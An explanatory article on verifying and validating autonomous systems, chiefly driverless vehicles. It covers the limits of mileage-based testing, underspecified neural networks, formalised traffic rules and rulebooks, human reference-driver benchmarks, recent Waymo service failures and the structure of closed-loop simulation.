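# Verification and validation of autonomous systems through modelling, simulation and hybrid design

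## What autonomous systems are and why ordinary testing cannot settle their safety

An autonomous system is a machine or program that pursues goals without a human operator, in surroundings that its designers cannot list in advance. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, warehouse robots and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Before such a system goes into service, someone has to show that it is fit for use, and someone else, usually a regulator or a customer, has to judge whether the demonstration is good enough. Engineers divide this work into verification, which shows that the system meets its specification, and validation, which shows that it is fit for its purpose in its real surroundings, including situations that the specification does not cover.

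A system can pass the first and fail the second. Suppose that a specification requires a car to brake for pedestrians and defines a pedestrian as a person walking upright. A car could satisfy it perfectly and still drive into someone in a wheelchair. Verification would find nothing wrong, because the fault lies in the specification. (Usage varies. Some industrial standards apply the word "validation" to a check of the finished product against its written safety requirements, which on the definitions above is verification.)

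### Automation and autonomy

Lifts and thermostats run without an operator, and engineers know how to test them. According to *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023), autonomous systems differ in what they must do between sensing and acting. The paper defines autonomy as the capability to achieve a set of coordinated goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in the environment, and it divides this capability into five functions. Perception and reflection interpret the surroundings, goal management and planning make the decisions, and knowledge management maintains the concepts that the other four use. A thermostat needs none of these functions because it only reads the temperature and applies a fixed rule.

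A hypothetical driverless shuttle illustrates the functions. It is carrying passengers around a town at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and approaching a pedestrian crossing, where a woman is standing at the kerb.

Perception uses camera images and other sensor signals to identify things for which the system has concepts, such as a pedestrian, a parked van or a crossing, and gives each a position and a speed. This is usually done by a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples. Reflection builds these findings into a model of the street and the shuttle itself, including what each object could do next, such as whether the woman may wait or step out. Goal management then selects, from a fixed stock of goals, a subset that the shuttle can pursue together in its present state. The shuttle always keeps the goal of avoiding a collision, but it drops the goal of a smooth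 ride for the passengers if she starts to cross. Planning converts the selected goals into commands to the brakes, motor and steering. Knowledge management supplies facts such as the speed at which an adult can walk, and adds new concepts or goals when experience shows they are needed.

The cycle then repeats. Sifakis and Harel put its length for safe driving at about a tenth of a second, in which the shuttle travels one metre. Reaching a destination can take hundreds of thousands of cycles, so each cycle starts with unfinished plans from the one before, and any new goal has to be compatible with them.

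The division is a proposed architecture, and its inventors have revised it. *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2020) called reflection "model update" and the fifth function "self-adaptation", and put more emphasis on a system that adjusts its own goals through learning. Not every vehicle has five separable parts, since some developers train a single network to go from camera images to driving commands. The list is still useful to a tester because a collision at the crossing could originate in any of the five functions. The network may have missed the woman, the model may have predicted that she would wait, or the planner may have braked too late.

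An autonomous system's surroundings cause as much trouble as its machinery. Harel and colleagues give the modest example of a robot that parks cars for customers. They ask whether it would discover a child left on the back seat or a dog lying under the car, and what it would do if somebody ran after it, yelling at it to stop. They attribute the difficulty to designers' limited control over the environment, new kinds of objects and events that appear after the design is finished, and the exponential growth in combinations of old and new. Twenty yes-or-no features of a street scene, such as rain, low sun or a bus at the stop, give more than a million combinations, and each further feature doubles the number.

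### The V-model and its two assumptions

Established practice in safety engineering follows the V-model, which pictures development as the letter V. Engineers work down the left arm, writing requirements for the whole system and dividing them into requirements for subsystems and then components. They build the components at the bottom. They then work up the right arm, testing the components, the subsystems and finally the complete system, each against the requirements at the same level on the left. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, recommends methods based on this model.

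The scheme depends on two assumptions. The first is that engineers know the requirements at the start and can state them clearly. The second is that they can divide the requirements among the components so that the system meets them if every component meets its share. Sifakis and Harel consider these assumptions unrealistic even for complex systems without any autonomy, because engineers usually modify existing systems and reuse large parts of them. Autonomy makes both assumptions much harder to defend.

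The requirement "Do not hit pedestrians" is clear enough for the hypothetical shuttle, but it does not settle how the shuttle should treat a woman who stands at the kerb and waves a friend across. A complete set of requirements would need a list of every situation the shuttle could meet, and nobody can write that list. Developers can shorten it by defining an operational design domain, the road, weather, speed and traffic conditions for which they intend the system, but even a single crossing in dry daylight can produce many situations they did not foresee.

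The second assumption holds for some parts and fails for others. An engineer can write a requirement for the brakes, such as a deceleration of 5 m/s² on command, and test it on a track. The perception requirement "detect pedestrians" has no such definition, and in practice the training examples stand in for one. It is also unclear how good detection has to be. Each consecutive cycle in which the network fails to detect the woman adds a metre to the distance the shuttle travels before it reacts, so five misses in a row add five metres. The tolerable error rate therefore depends on how the misses cluster in time and on what the planner does during a gap, neither of which is a property of the perception component alone.

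Dividing requirements between vehicles also causes problems. Sifakis and Harel give the example of four cars that arrive at a four-way stop together. Each car follows the right-of-way rule and would pass its own test, but each waits for another, so none of them moves.

They conclude that the V-model is not applicable to autonomous systems. That seems about right for the shuttle's perception but too sweeping for its brakes. They also concede that no rigorous method has replaced it. Much of the software industry has moved to agile methods, in which design and coding proceed together and requirements change along the way, but it remains an open problem how to work this way and still provide the guarantees that a safety-critical product needs.

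### Counting miles

Because the requirements are so hard to write, a developer might instead put the vehicle on the road and count what goes wrong. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how much driving this would take.

Let *r* be the rate at which human drivers cause deaths, per mile, and suppose that an autonomous car is exactly as dangerous. The probability that it covers *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which for small *r* is very close to e^(−*rn*). A tester who wants to claim with confidence *C* that the car's rate is below *r* needs a run so long that a car with rate *r* would get through it without a death with probability only 1 − *C*. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 1 − *C* and solving gives

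*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher, autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, three times the average distance between deaths under human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

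This is the lowest requirement, since it assumes that nobody dies. One death during testing raises it to about 435 million miles under Kalra and Paddock's more general formula. They also asked how much driving more informative claims would require, and repeated the calculation for injuries and crashes.

| Miles needed at 95% confidence to show that… | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
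|---|---|---|---|
| the rate is no higher than the human one, with no failures observed | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the rate lies within 20% of an estimate equal to the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| the rate is 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The closer an autonomous car's death rate is to that of human drivers, the more test miles are needed to detect a difference. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

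Road testing can therefore provide useful evidence about ordinary crashes, and a determined developer could achieve the figures in the right-hand columns. Applying that evidence to deaths means assuming that a vehicle which seldom has minor crashes also seldom has fatal ones. That may be roughly true of human drivers, but autonomous vehicles can fail in ways that people do not, so the assumption would need separate evidence for them.

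The figures have their own limits. The benchmark covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, so a town shuttle would need a benchmark for town streets. The benchmark also changes over time. The American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. The fleet of 100 cars was larger than any that Kalra and Paddock knew of, and a larger fleet would reduce the years of testing in proportion. But a fleet that drives hundreds of millions of miles a year is very likely already in public service, so the evidence would come too late to inform the decision to deploy it.

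A more basic objection to the calculation is that it assumes the tester knows only the car's mileage. In December 2025 a contributor to a mailing-list discussion of *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, who had re-analysed the problem with colleagues, called this unrealistic. Developers take many precautions before the first test drive, and these justify some confidence in advance, so it is better to ask how much the driving adds. The contributor's answer was that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence was justified before it.

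### The same limit in aviation software

Aviation faced this difficulty long before driverless cars did. Critical systems on civil airliners are usually required to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out that this requirement still leaves a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

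Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for such a figure. They considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Running 10,000 copies in parallel cuts the expected wait to 114 years, but stopping the test after one failure leaves very large statistical errors.

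Testing still takes too long if developers correct faults as they appear and use a model to extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from an earlier experiment, which had recorded a program's failure rate after each correction. According to the model, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 faults were removed. The last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear, because the faults that remain late in testing seldom cause failures.

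Littlewood and Strigini came at the problem from the side of belief, and treated validation as a matter of gaining justified confidence that a system meets its reliability goal. Suppose that a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing and that the observer began with no opinion about its reliability. On their analysis, the probability that it will run for a further *t* hours without failing is

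*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, an observer can give only even odds that the next 1,000 will also be failure-free. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer must first watch a billion hours without failure or start with strong, well-founded prior confidence. A good record with the development method provides less of that confidence than one might hope. If a method has succeeded on all of *n* earlier products, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that it succeeds on the next. After ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure on the next product is still one in twelve.

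Repairing a fault can also introduce a new one, and the harm the new fault might do has no upper bound, so a tester cannot simply apply the old record to the repaired program. This problem recurs with every over-the-air software update to a car.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for software at the most demanding safety level, but that another part acknowledges such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

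Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, explained that they had meant these results to show how much evidence a given claim needs, not to set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, as readers have sometimes assumed. The amount of evidence that is feasible to collect differs between systems and changes with technology. Fast, cheap computers had already made it possible to run very long tests on emulated hardware. Doubt then shifts to other questions, particularly whether the test equipment is faithful and whether the check that decides pass or fail is correct. Simulated driving also makes very long tests possible and raises the same doubts.

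### What developers report doing

Information about actual practice is scarce and rather old. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports an anonymous survey conducted from April to June 2019. Only 32 to 34 of the 110 qualifying respondents answered the questions about how they verified and validated autonomous components. Eighteen out of 32 (56%) said that they had specifically verified and validated the autonomous functions; seven had not, and the question did not apply to the other seven. Simulation-based testing was the most common method at 20%, followed by unit and integration testing at 19% and manual reviews at 18%, though with so few respondents that order means little. Automated analysis of models was the least common, at 3%.

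Forty per cent of the respondents worked in the space industry and 9% in the automotive industry, and only 12% of the components they described used machine learning. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how a driverless-car company works today. But it suggests that many experienced engineers had no separate procedure for the autonomous part of their system, even though respondents reported moderate or major difficulty with an uncertain environment for 57% of the components.

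### The evidence that the shuttle needs

Suppose the invented shuttle is travelling at 10 m/s when a pedestrian steps into the road, and that its brakes take effect half a second later and slow it at 5 m/s². It travels 10 × 0.5 = 5 m during the delay and 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m while braking, so its stopping distance is 15 m. If the pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead, the shuttle stops in time, but if she steps out 12 m ahead and it brakes in a straight line, it reaches her at about 5.5 m/s.

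Each number in the sum needs a different kind of evidence. Track tests can establish the braking figure, on wet and dry surfaces and with the shuttle empty and full. Once the figures are given, the 15 m can be proved without any test driving. The half-second is harder to establish because it includes the time a neural network takes to recognise a person, which varies with light, clothing and whatever else is in the street. The developer therefore needs statistics from a large number of varied scenes. The case at 12 m is a question about requirements, because somebody has to decide whether the shuttle should slow down whenever a person stands near the kerb, and by how much.

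Simulation is the practical way to run the crossing many thousands of times with different pedestrians, weather and sight lines, including cases too dangerous to stage. The results are weak evidence until the developer has compared them with runs of the real shuttle. The developer can also make the shuttle easier to verify through hybrid design, which combines learned parts with parts that engineers write and analyse explicitly. For example, the braking rule can be kept separate from the network that recognises people, so that engineers can prove properties of the rule. On the road, a monitor has to check for conditions that invalidate the figures, such as ice that cuts the deceleration to 2 m/s² and lengthens the stop from 15 m to 30 m. Finally, the developer has to assemble all this into a safety case, a structured argument that the shuttle is acceptably safe for its stated use, in a form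 that a regulator can check.

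## Writing requirements for a system whose behaviour cannot be fully specified

No moving vehicle can meet the requirement "never touch a pedestrian", though it is an obvious first one to write for the hypothetical shuttle. The shuttle needs 15 m to stop from 10 m/s, so it may hit anyone who steps out closer than that. Good and bad shuttles would therefore both fail. "Avoid every avoidable collision" is achievable, but someone must define "avoidable", and the definition must account for the shuttle's speed before the pedestrian stepped out.

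On 23 January 2026, during drop-off time near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, struck a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation. A braking test cannot determine how fast a car should drive past double-parked vehicles outside a school.

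### Why the specification stays incomplete

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between people's broad, partly unspoken intentions for a system and the explicit, limited specification that engineers work from. The paper traces the gap to the complexity and unpredictability of the system and its surroundings, and to the transfer of decisions from people to the machine. The gap has moral and legal consequences too, because if nobody could have specified the behaviour that caused an injury, it becomes hard to say who is responsible and who owes the victim compensation.

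Even an experienced developer cannot list every situation an autonomous system will meet. Before Waymo started driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, it built a collection of test scenarios from crash records, its own driving data and expert analysis. It then checked the collection against 419 simulated collisions, each derived from a road test in which the human test driver had taken over. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) reports that the collection did not cover 106 of the collisions (25%). Of these, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in ways the engineers had not thought of.

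Law and custom also leave some decisions to judgement. A duty to drive with due care applies to every situation only because it leaves the driver to judge what care requires at the time, and a court to judge it afterwards. The shuttle's developer has to make that judgement in advance, for every parked van the shuttle might meet. Norms also conflict, so a driver who meets an obstacle may have to choose between stopping in the road and crossing a solid line.

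Learned components leave part of the machine's own behaviour unspecified. Developers usually train a neural network until it performs well on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that many different networks can pass such a test equally well, and that the training procedure then returns an arbitrary one of them. The paper calls such a procedure underspecified.

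Their clearest experiment used ResNet-50, a standard image-classification network, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 50 copies that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images the average fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones. A larger model trained on far more data did much better on average, but the standard deviation across its copies was still 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

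The spread in performance matters more here than the fall. Misleading training data tend to give every accurate network the same defect. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Underspecification, by contrast, leaves identically trained networks with different defects. Two versions of the shuttle's perception network could have the same test score but differ in how often they miss a person against low sun, and a retrained version could differ from both. Evidence about one version therefore does not automatically apply to the next.

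D'Amour and colleagues cite earlier work showing that many models can fit the same data, and they demonstrate the practical effect in production-grade systems, including classifiers for retinal scans and skin photographs. Miller, Taori and colleagues later compared a wide range of models in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) and found that those with higher accuracy on ordinary data were usually also more accurate on shifted data, with exceptions for some kinds of shift. Because their comparison includes both good and bad models, near-identical copies could still vary widely in their accuracy on shifted data. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee, Yao and Finn proposed training several predictors that agree on the training data but disagree on unlabelled examples from the new setting, then using a little extra information to pick one. This makes explicit a choice that is otherwise hidden,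 but someone still has to decide which behaviour is right.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stating the required behaviour and testing it directly. A tester can compare performance across subgroups, shift the whole test set in a known way, or change one feature of an image and see whether the output changes. The shuttle, for example, could be required to detect people in wheelchairs at the same rate as people on foot. Each such requirement gives the training procedure less freedom, but someone has to think of it first.

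### Limiting where and when the system may operate

The most direct way to shrink the problem is to narrow the operational design domain (ODD), for instance to certain streets or hours of the day.

Waymo's move from Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, to San Francisco and downtown Phoenix shows how the choice of domain affects testing. The new domain had a maximum speed limit of 30 mph instead of 45 and no roundabouts or tunnels, so Waymo could drop the scenarios that depended on them. But it had light-rail crossings at junctions and eight to nine times as many pedestrians, and groups of more than 20 people within ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in Chandler. Waymo's engineers therefore staged new scenarios on a test track, including a pedestrian who breaks out of a crowd and one who jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

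Somebody had to look at the streets and imagine those scenarios, because a list of road features does not produce them. The domain's borders are also hard to enforce. The shuttle's developer can exclude streets where vans park beside a crossing, but a van may still park beside a crossing on a permitted street. Fog or a power cut can take even a stationary vehicle outside its domain.

A regulator can also restrict the domain a developer has chosen. In 2022 Waymo's ride-hailing domain left out freeways, which Kusano and colleagues described as a possible later addition. Waymo did add them, but in November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles ordered it to stop driving on them. Waymo connected the order with recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). A domain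 that simply includes "freeways" is too coarse for this hazard because it also includes freeways with roadworks.

### Sorting scenarios by what is known

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work exactly as designed but be unable to pick out a dark coat at dusk. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions.

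The standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or hazardous. For the shuttle, a woman waiting at the kerb in daylight is a known safe scenario, and a person emerging from behind a van is a known hazardous one. Engineers deal with known hazards by improving the design or restricting the system's use until the remaining risk is acceptable. They look for unknown hazards through varied testing, and each one they find becomes a known hazard that they can work on.

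The scheme gives developers a sensible order of work and a place to record what they do not know. It does not measure how much remains in the unknown hazardous part. Waymo's 25% measures how often road testing was still turning up something new at one point in time. A falling percentage would be encouraging, but rare hazards could stay hidden for a long time. The division also assumes that people agree on what counts as hazardous. If passing a van at 10 m/s is acceptable, the scenario belongs with the safe ones, so classifying it depends on the same judgement that the requirement was supposed to supply.

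### Turning traffic law into formulas

Some rules of the road are precise enough for a computer to check. Under Texas law, a driver approaching a school bus that has stopped with its stop signals on must stop and remain stopped. An engineer can write this in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until some event. Once the vehicle has stopped for the bus, its speed must stay at zero until the signals are off. A program can then check a recorded or simulated drive for every violation.

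Other rules need interpretation before they can be formalised. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) translates German motorway rules in this way. German law forbids drivers to brake hard without a compelling reason, so the formal version has to define what counts as hard braking and which reasons are compelling. Whoever sets these definitions is, to a small extent, making law, but the definitions are explicit, so lawyers can inspect them and object.

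Formalisation leaves two problems unsolved. First, the school bus formula refers to "signals on", which only a perception system or a person can determine on the road, so a vehicle may obey the formula while relying on a false reading. Second, a list of formulas does not specify what a vehicle should do when it cannot obey them all.

### Ranking rules that conflict

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, designed a formalism called a rulebook for specifying how a vehicle should behave when it cannot obey every rule (*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, 2019). Each rule is a function *r* that gives every possible outcome *x* a violation score *r*(*x*), which is zero for full compliance and positive otherwise. An outcome is a complete course of events, including the movements of other road users. The score for a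 speed limit could be the time the car spends above it, and the score for a collision could be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. The scores matter because a vehicle that has to break a rule should still break it as little as possible.

The rulebook then ranks the rules, though it need not rank every pair. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule *r* that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranking rule *r*′ with

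*r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*)

One of the paper's examples fits the shuttle and its parked van quite well. The vehicle can wait behind the obstacle, squeeze past it within the lane, or leave more clearance by crossing the lane marking, on either a shorter or a longer route. Suppose that "do not remain blocked" ranks highest, "keep to the lane" and "keep your distance from obstacles" rank below it with no order between them, and "take the shorter path" comes last. Every way past the van is then better than waiting, and the shorter detour is better than the longer one. This ranking does not settle whether squeezing past is better than crossing the marking. If somebody ranks the lane above clearance, the vehicle squeezes past, and with the opposite ranking it takes the shorter detour.

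This incompleteness is deliberate. Censi and colleagues prove that three operations never reverse a strict preference already in the rulebook: ranking two previously unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank by a suitable formula, and adding a new rule at the very bottom. A public authority could therefore fix the important priorities and leave the details to developers. Censi and colleagues suggest that, ideally, national regulations based on public discussion should set the priorities. But a safety rule discovered after deployment will usually belong near the top, and the proof does not cover rules added there.

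Strict ranking can also have unwelcome results. In another example, the rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that are the vehicle's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car hits an obstacle in its own lane rather than swerving into an oncoming vehicle. Applied literally, the same ranking would make the car hit a pedestrian who stepped out illegally rather than scrape a parked car, because even a small violation of the higher rule outweighs any violation of the lower one. The result depends heavily on how the designer ranks the rules, and putting injury to people first could avoid it.

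### Comparing the system with a reference driver

Another way to define "avoidable" is by what a competent and careful human driver would have avoided, the standard used in UN Regulation 157 for cars that drive themselves within a motorway lane. The regulation includes computer models of such a driver, which help to sort dangerous situations into preventable and unpreventable ones. In one model, for a vehicle that cuts in ahead, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²).

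At the shuttle's crossing, the driver in this model would need about 18 m to stop from 10 m/s, even if the brakes reached full force immediately. If the developer used the model as a benchmark, a collision with someone who steps out 16 m ahead would therefore count as unpreventable, although the shuttle can stop in 15 m. The model was not made for pedestrians, and nobody should use it for them unaltered. But the example shows that a system can meet a human benchmark and still fail in ways it could have avoided.

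Waymo uses a more demanding model called NIEON, which represents a non-impaired driver with their eyes on the conflict. Kusano and colleagues say no human driver performs at this level all the time, since everyone looks away from the road now and then. The model's response time is based on data from human drivers who were looking at the conflict when it began. It increases linearly with the time over which the surprising event unfolds, so the model responds quickly to an abrupt event. The simulation then tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and uses the best of the three results, whereas a real driver has to choose one without knowing the outcome.

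For the San Francisco and Phoenix service, Waymo ran its software and the model through more than 13,000 simulated scenarios in which another road user does something surprising. Pedestrians or cyclists featured in 48% of them and vehicles in the rest. Waymo divided the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. It compared the number of collisions and the number likely to cause serious injury, and required its software to do at least as well as the model on both measures, in each group and for each of the two broad classes of road user. It classed a collision as likely to cause serious injury if the predicted probability of such injury reached 5% for collisions between vehicles, 10% for those involving most pedestrians and cyclists, or 1.5% for those involving children on foot. The software met these requirements.

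A smaller study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, which Waymo first circulated in 2022, tested Waymo's software and the NIEON model in 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes, all started by other road users. The NIEON model prevented ten of the collisions, made five less severe and left one no less severe. It reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, compared with 93% for Waymo's software. Sixteen cases are few, and Waymo conducted both studies with its own simulator, but they show that engineers can calculate how a system compares with a careful driver.

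Whether "as good as a competent human" is a testable requirement is still disputed. Its defenders can point out that it can be checked for each event, unlike a limit on the overall crash rate, and that it does not require the impossible. Kusano and colleagues add that comparing results separately for each kind of conflict prevents good results in one kind from hiding poor results in another. They do not require their software to outperform the model in every scenario, partly because the model's manoeuvre is chosen with the advantage of hindsight.

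Critics doubt that the models represent the driver they are named after. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, ask in their subtitle how competent and careful the UN models are. NIEON's standard is also adjustable, because Waymo can make the model respond faster or slower by changing one parameter. Waymo sets a stricter value for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles, and says it will keep tightening both. That policy is responsible, but it lets the company under test decide how well a competent human drives.

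Separating verification from validation makes the dispute clearer. Once the model, its parameters and the scenarios are fixed, verifying the requirement "no worse than the model" is as feasible as testing a braking distance. Whether the model fairly represents careful driving is a validation question, which running more scenarios will not answer.

A reference driver also gives little guidance on how to approach a danger. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish the ability to stay out of a conflict from the response once a conflict has begun, and NIEON serves as a benchmark for the response. The two are hard to separate in practice. One new version of Waymo's software braked early for a crossing pedestrian where the previous version had passed close by, and it had more simulated contacts as a result. Waymo still judged the new behaviour more cautious. The change in approach had also changed when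 the reference model began to react, so the model was not an independent standard for the approach.

### Two failures in service

Waymo's trouble with school buses involved a clear rule and a well-known situation. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a robotaxi in Georgia failed to stop properly for a bus. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA in December, describes vehicles that had stopped, or were stopping, for a bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. It also mentions features that keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles. If those features contributed to the early departures, the fault lay in how two reasonable rules combined.

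By then every affected car had new software. Waymo believed this was sufficient and refused a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 12 January 2026, however, another car passed a bus in Austin while children were boarding. According to the federal accident investigators' preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car stopped correctly, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

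The formula for the school-bus rule would not have helped here, because the false information came from a person. The system lacked a requirement for what the car should do when its own sensors suggest a stopped school bus and the assistant denies it. Remaining stopped would have been the safer choice. Comparing collisions would not have exposed the problem either, because no crash occurred. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which is a problem for basing the standard on what drivers actually do.

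NHTSA has not settled whether the recall worked. It began a formal query, covering 2,895 vehicles, in November 2026. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

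The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 exposed a different omission. A substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo required its cars to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they got past 7,000 such lights that day, according to the company's count, reported in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But the cars occasionally asked a remote assistant to confirm their choice. With lights out across the city, these requests arrived faster than Waymo could answer them, as the company acknowledged in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive.

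According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a later Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company review of city documents, counts stops instead of cars and gives almost 1,600 that lasted two minutes or longer.

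Stopping to ask for confirmation is a cautious rule for one car at a junction where the traffic lights are out, but it rested on the unstated assumption that few cars would ask at once. According to a news report reproduced by LexisNexis (2025), Waymo said it was adapting its confirmation process, which dated from early deployment, to its present scale. It also began to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer requests. In the same report, Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, two academic specialists in autonomous vehicles, argued that operators should face additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. That seems right, because a requirement for one vehicle cannot limit how many vehicles fail together.

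### Who decides how fast to pass the van

Suppose that a parked van hides the kerb from the invented shuttle, and that a person could first come into view 8 m ahead. With a half-second delay and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the shuttle can stop within a distance *d* if its speed *v* satisfies

0.5*v* + *v*²/10 ≤ *d*

For *d* = 8 m, the highest allowed speed is about 6.8 m/s, or 24 km/h. Driving 20 m at that speed takes about a second longer than at 10 m/s.

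| Distance at which a person may appear | Highest speed that allows a stop | Time to drive 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 10 m/s | 2.0 s |
| 8 m | 6.8 m/s | 2.9 s |
| 4 m | 4.3 m/s | 4.7 s |
| 2 m | 2.6 m/s | 7.6 s |

The equation does not determine *d*. A child could appear directly in front of the bumper as the shuttle draws level with the van, and then no speed above zero would be low enough to avoid a collision. Choosing 8 m therefore means protecting people who appear at that distance and accepting some risk to those who appear closer.

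None of the remedies by itself determines how fast the shuttle should pass a parked van. The speed limit allows 10 m/s, and "due care" probably requires a lower speed but doesn't specify one. If a designer applied a rulebook that ranks injury above delay to the risk of injury, the slower speed would always be required, and the shuttle would pass every van very slowly. A reference driver gives a usable answer only if its designer has included how careful people slow down near parked vehicles.

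If nobody else sets the shuttle's stopping distance, the developer will. It has the best data on how often people emerge from behind vans, but it also gains from faster journeys, while pedestrians carry most of the risk. It would be better for the town or the national regulator to set the distance, after hearing evidence about injuries and delays, and for the developer to show that the shuttle complies. The requirement could then read: "When a parked vehicle hides the kerb, the shuttle must travel slowly enough to stop within 8 m." Testers can check this on a track and in simulation, and residents who think 8 m is too short know which body to ask for a change.

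## Building the simulation, the scenarios and the pass or fail checks

The developer needs three programs to test in simulation whether the invented shuttle passes parked vans slowly enough. Sifakis and Harel call them the simulator, the scenario generator and the monitor. The simulator computes what happens in the street, the scenario generator controls the van and the pedestrian, and the monitor checks whether the shuttle met the requirement.

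### One cycle of a simulated test

The simulator advances in short steps. At the start of each step, it sends every agent (the shuttle, the other vehicles and the pedestrians) the relevant facts about its neighbourhood, along with any request from the scenario generator, such as "step off the kerb now". Each agent computes its response and returns its new state. The simulator then combines these states into a new configuration, which holds the state of everything in the street and its position on a map of lanes, crossings and signs. The map is necessary because the rules depend on location. For example, a shuttle may be right to stop before a crossing but not on it.

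The monitor and the scenario generator both receive the growing sequence of configurations, called a run. The monitor checks the run against the requirements while the simulation continues, and returns a verdict and measurements such as the smallest distance so far. The scenario generator uses these to choose its next action. If the shuttle slowed early, the generator can send the pedestrian out later next time. But its requests have to fit the agents' own behaviour. If the scenario commands a car to accelerate while the car's collision avoidance commands it to brake, the test no longer has a clear meaning.

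Suppose the invented shuttle's simulator takes 20 steps a second. At 10 m/s the shuttle covers half a metre per step, and a ten-second encounter at the crossing takes 200 steps.

This is closed-loop simulation, because the shuttle's braking at one step changes what its cameras show at the next. A developer can also feed recorded images to the perception network and count its mistakes, which takes far fewer resources. But the recording stays the same whatever the network outputs, so this test cannot show where the shuttle would end up after recognising someone late. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, cites evidence that the two methods can give different results about which inputs cause failures.

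### Realism and semantic awareness

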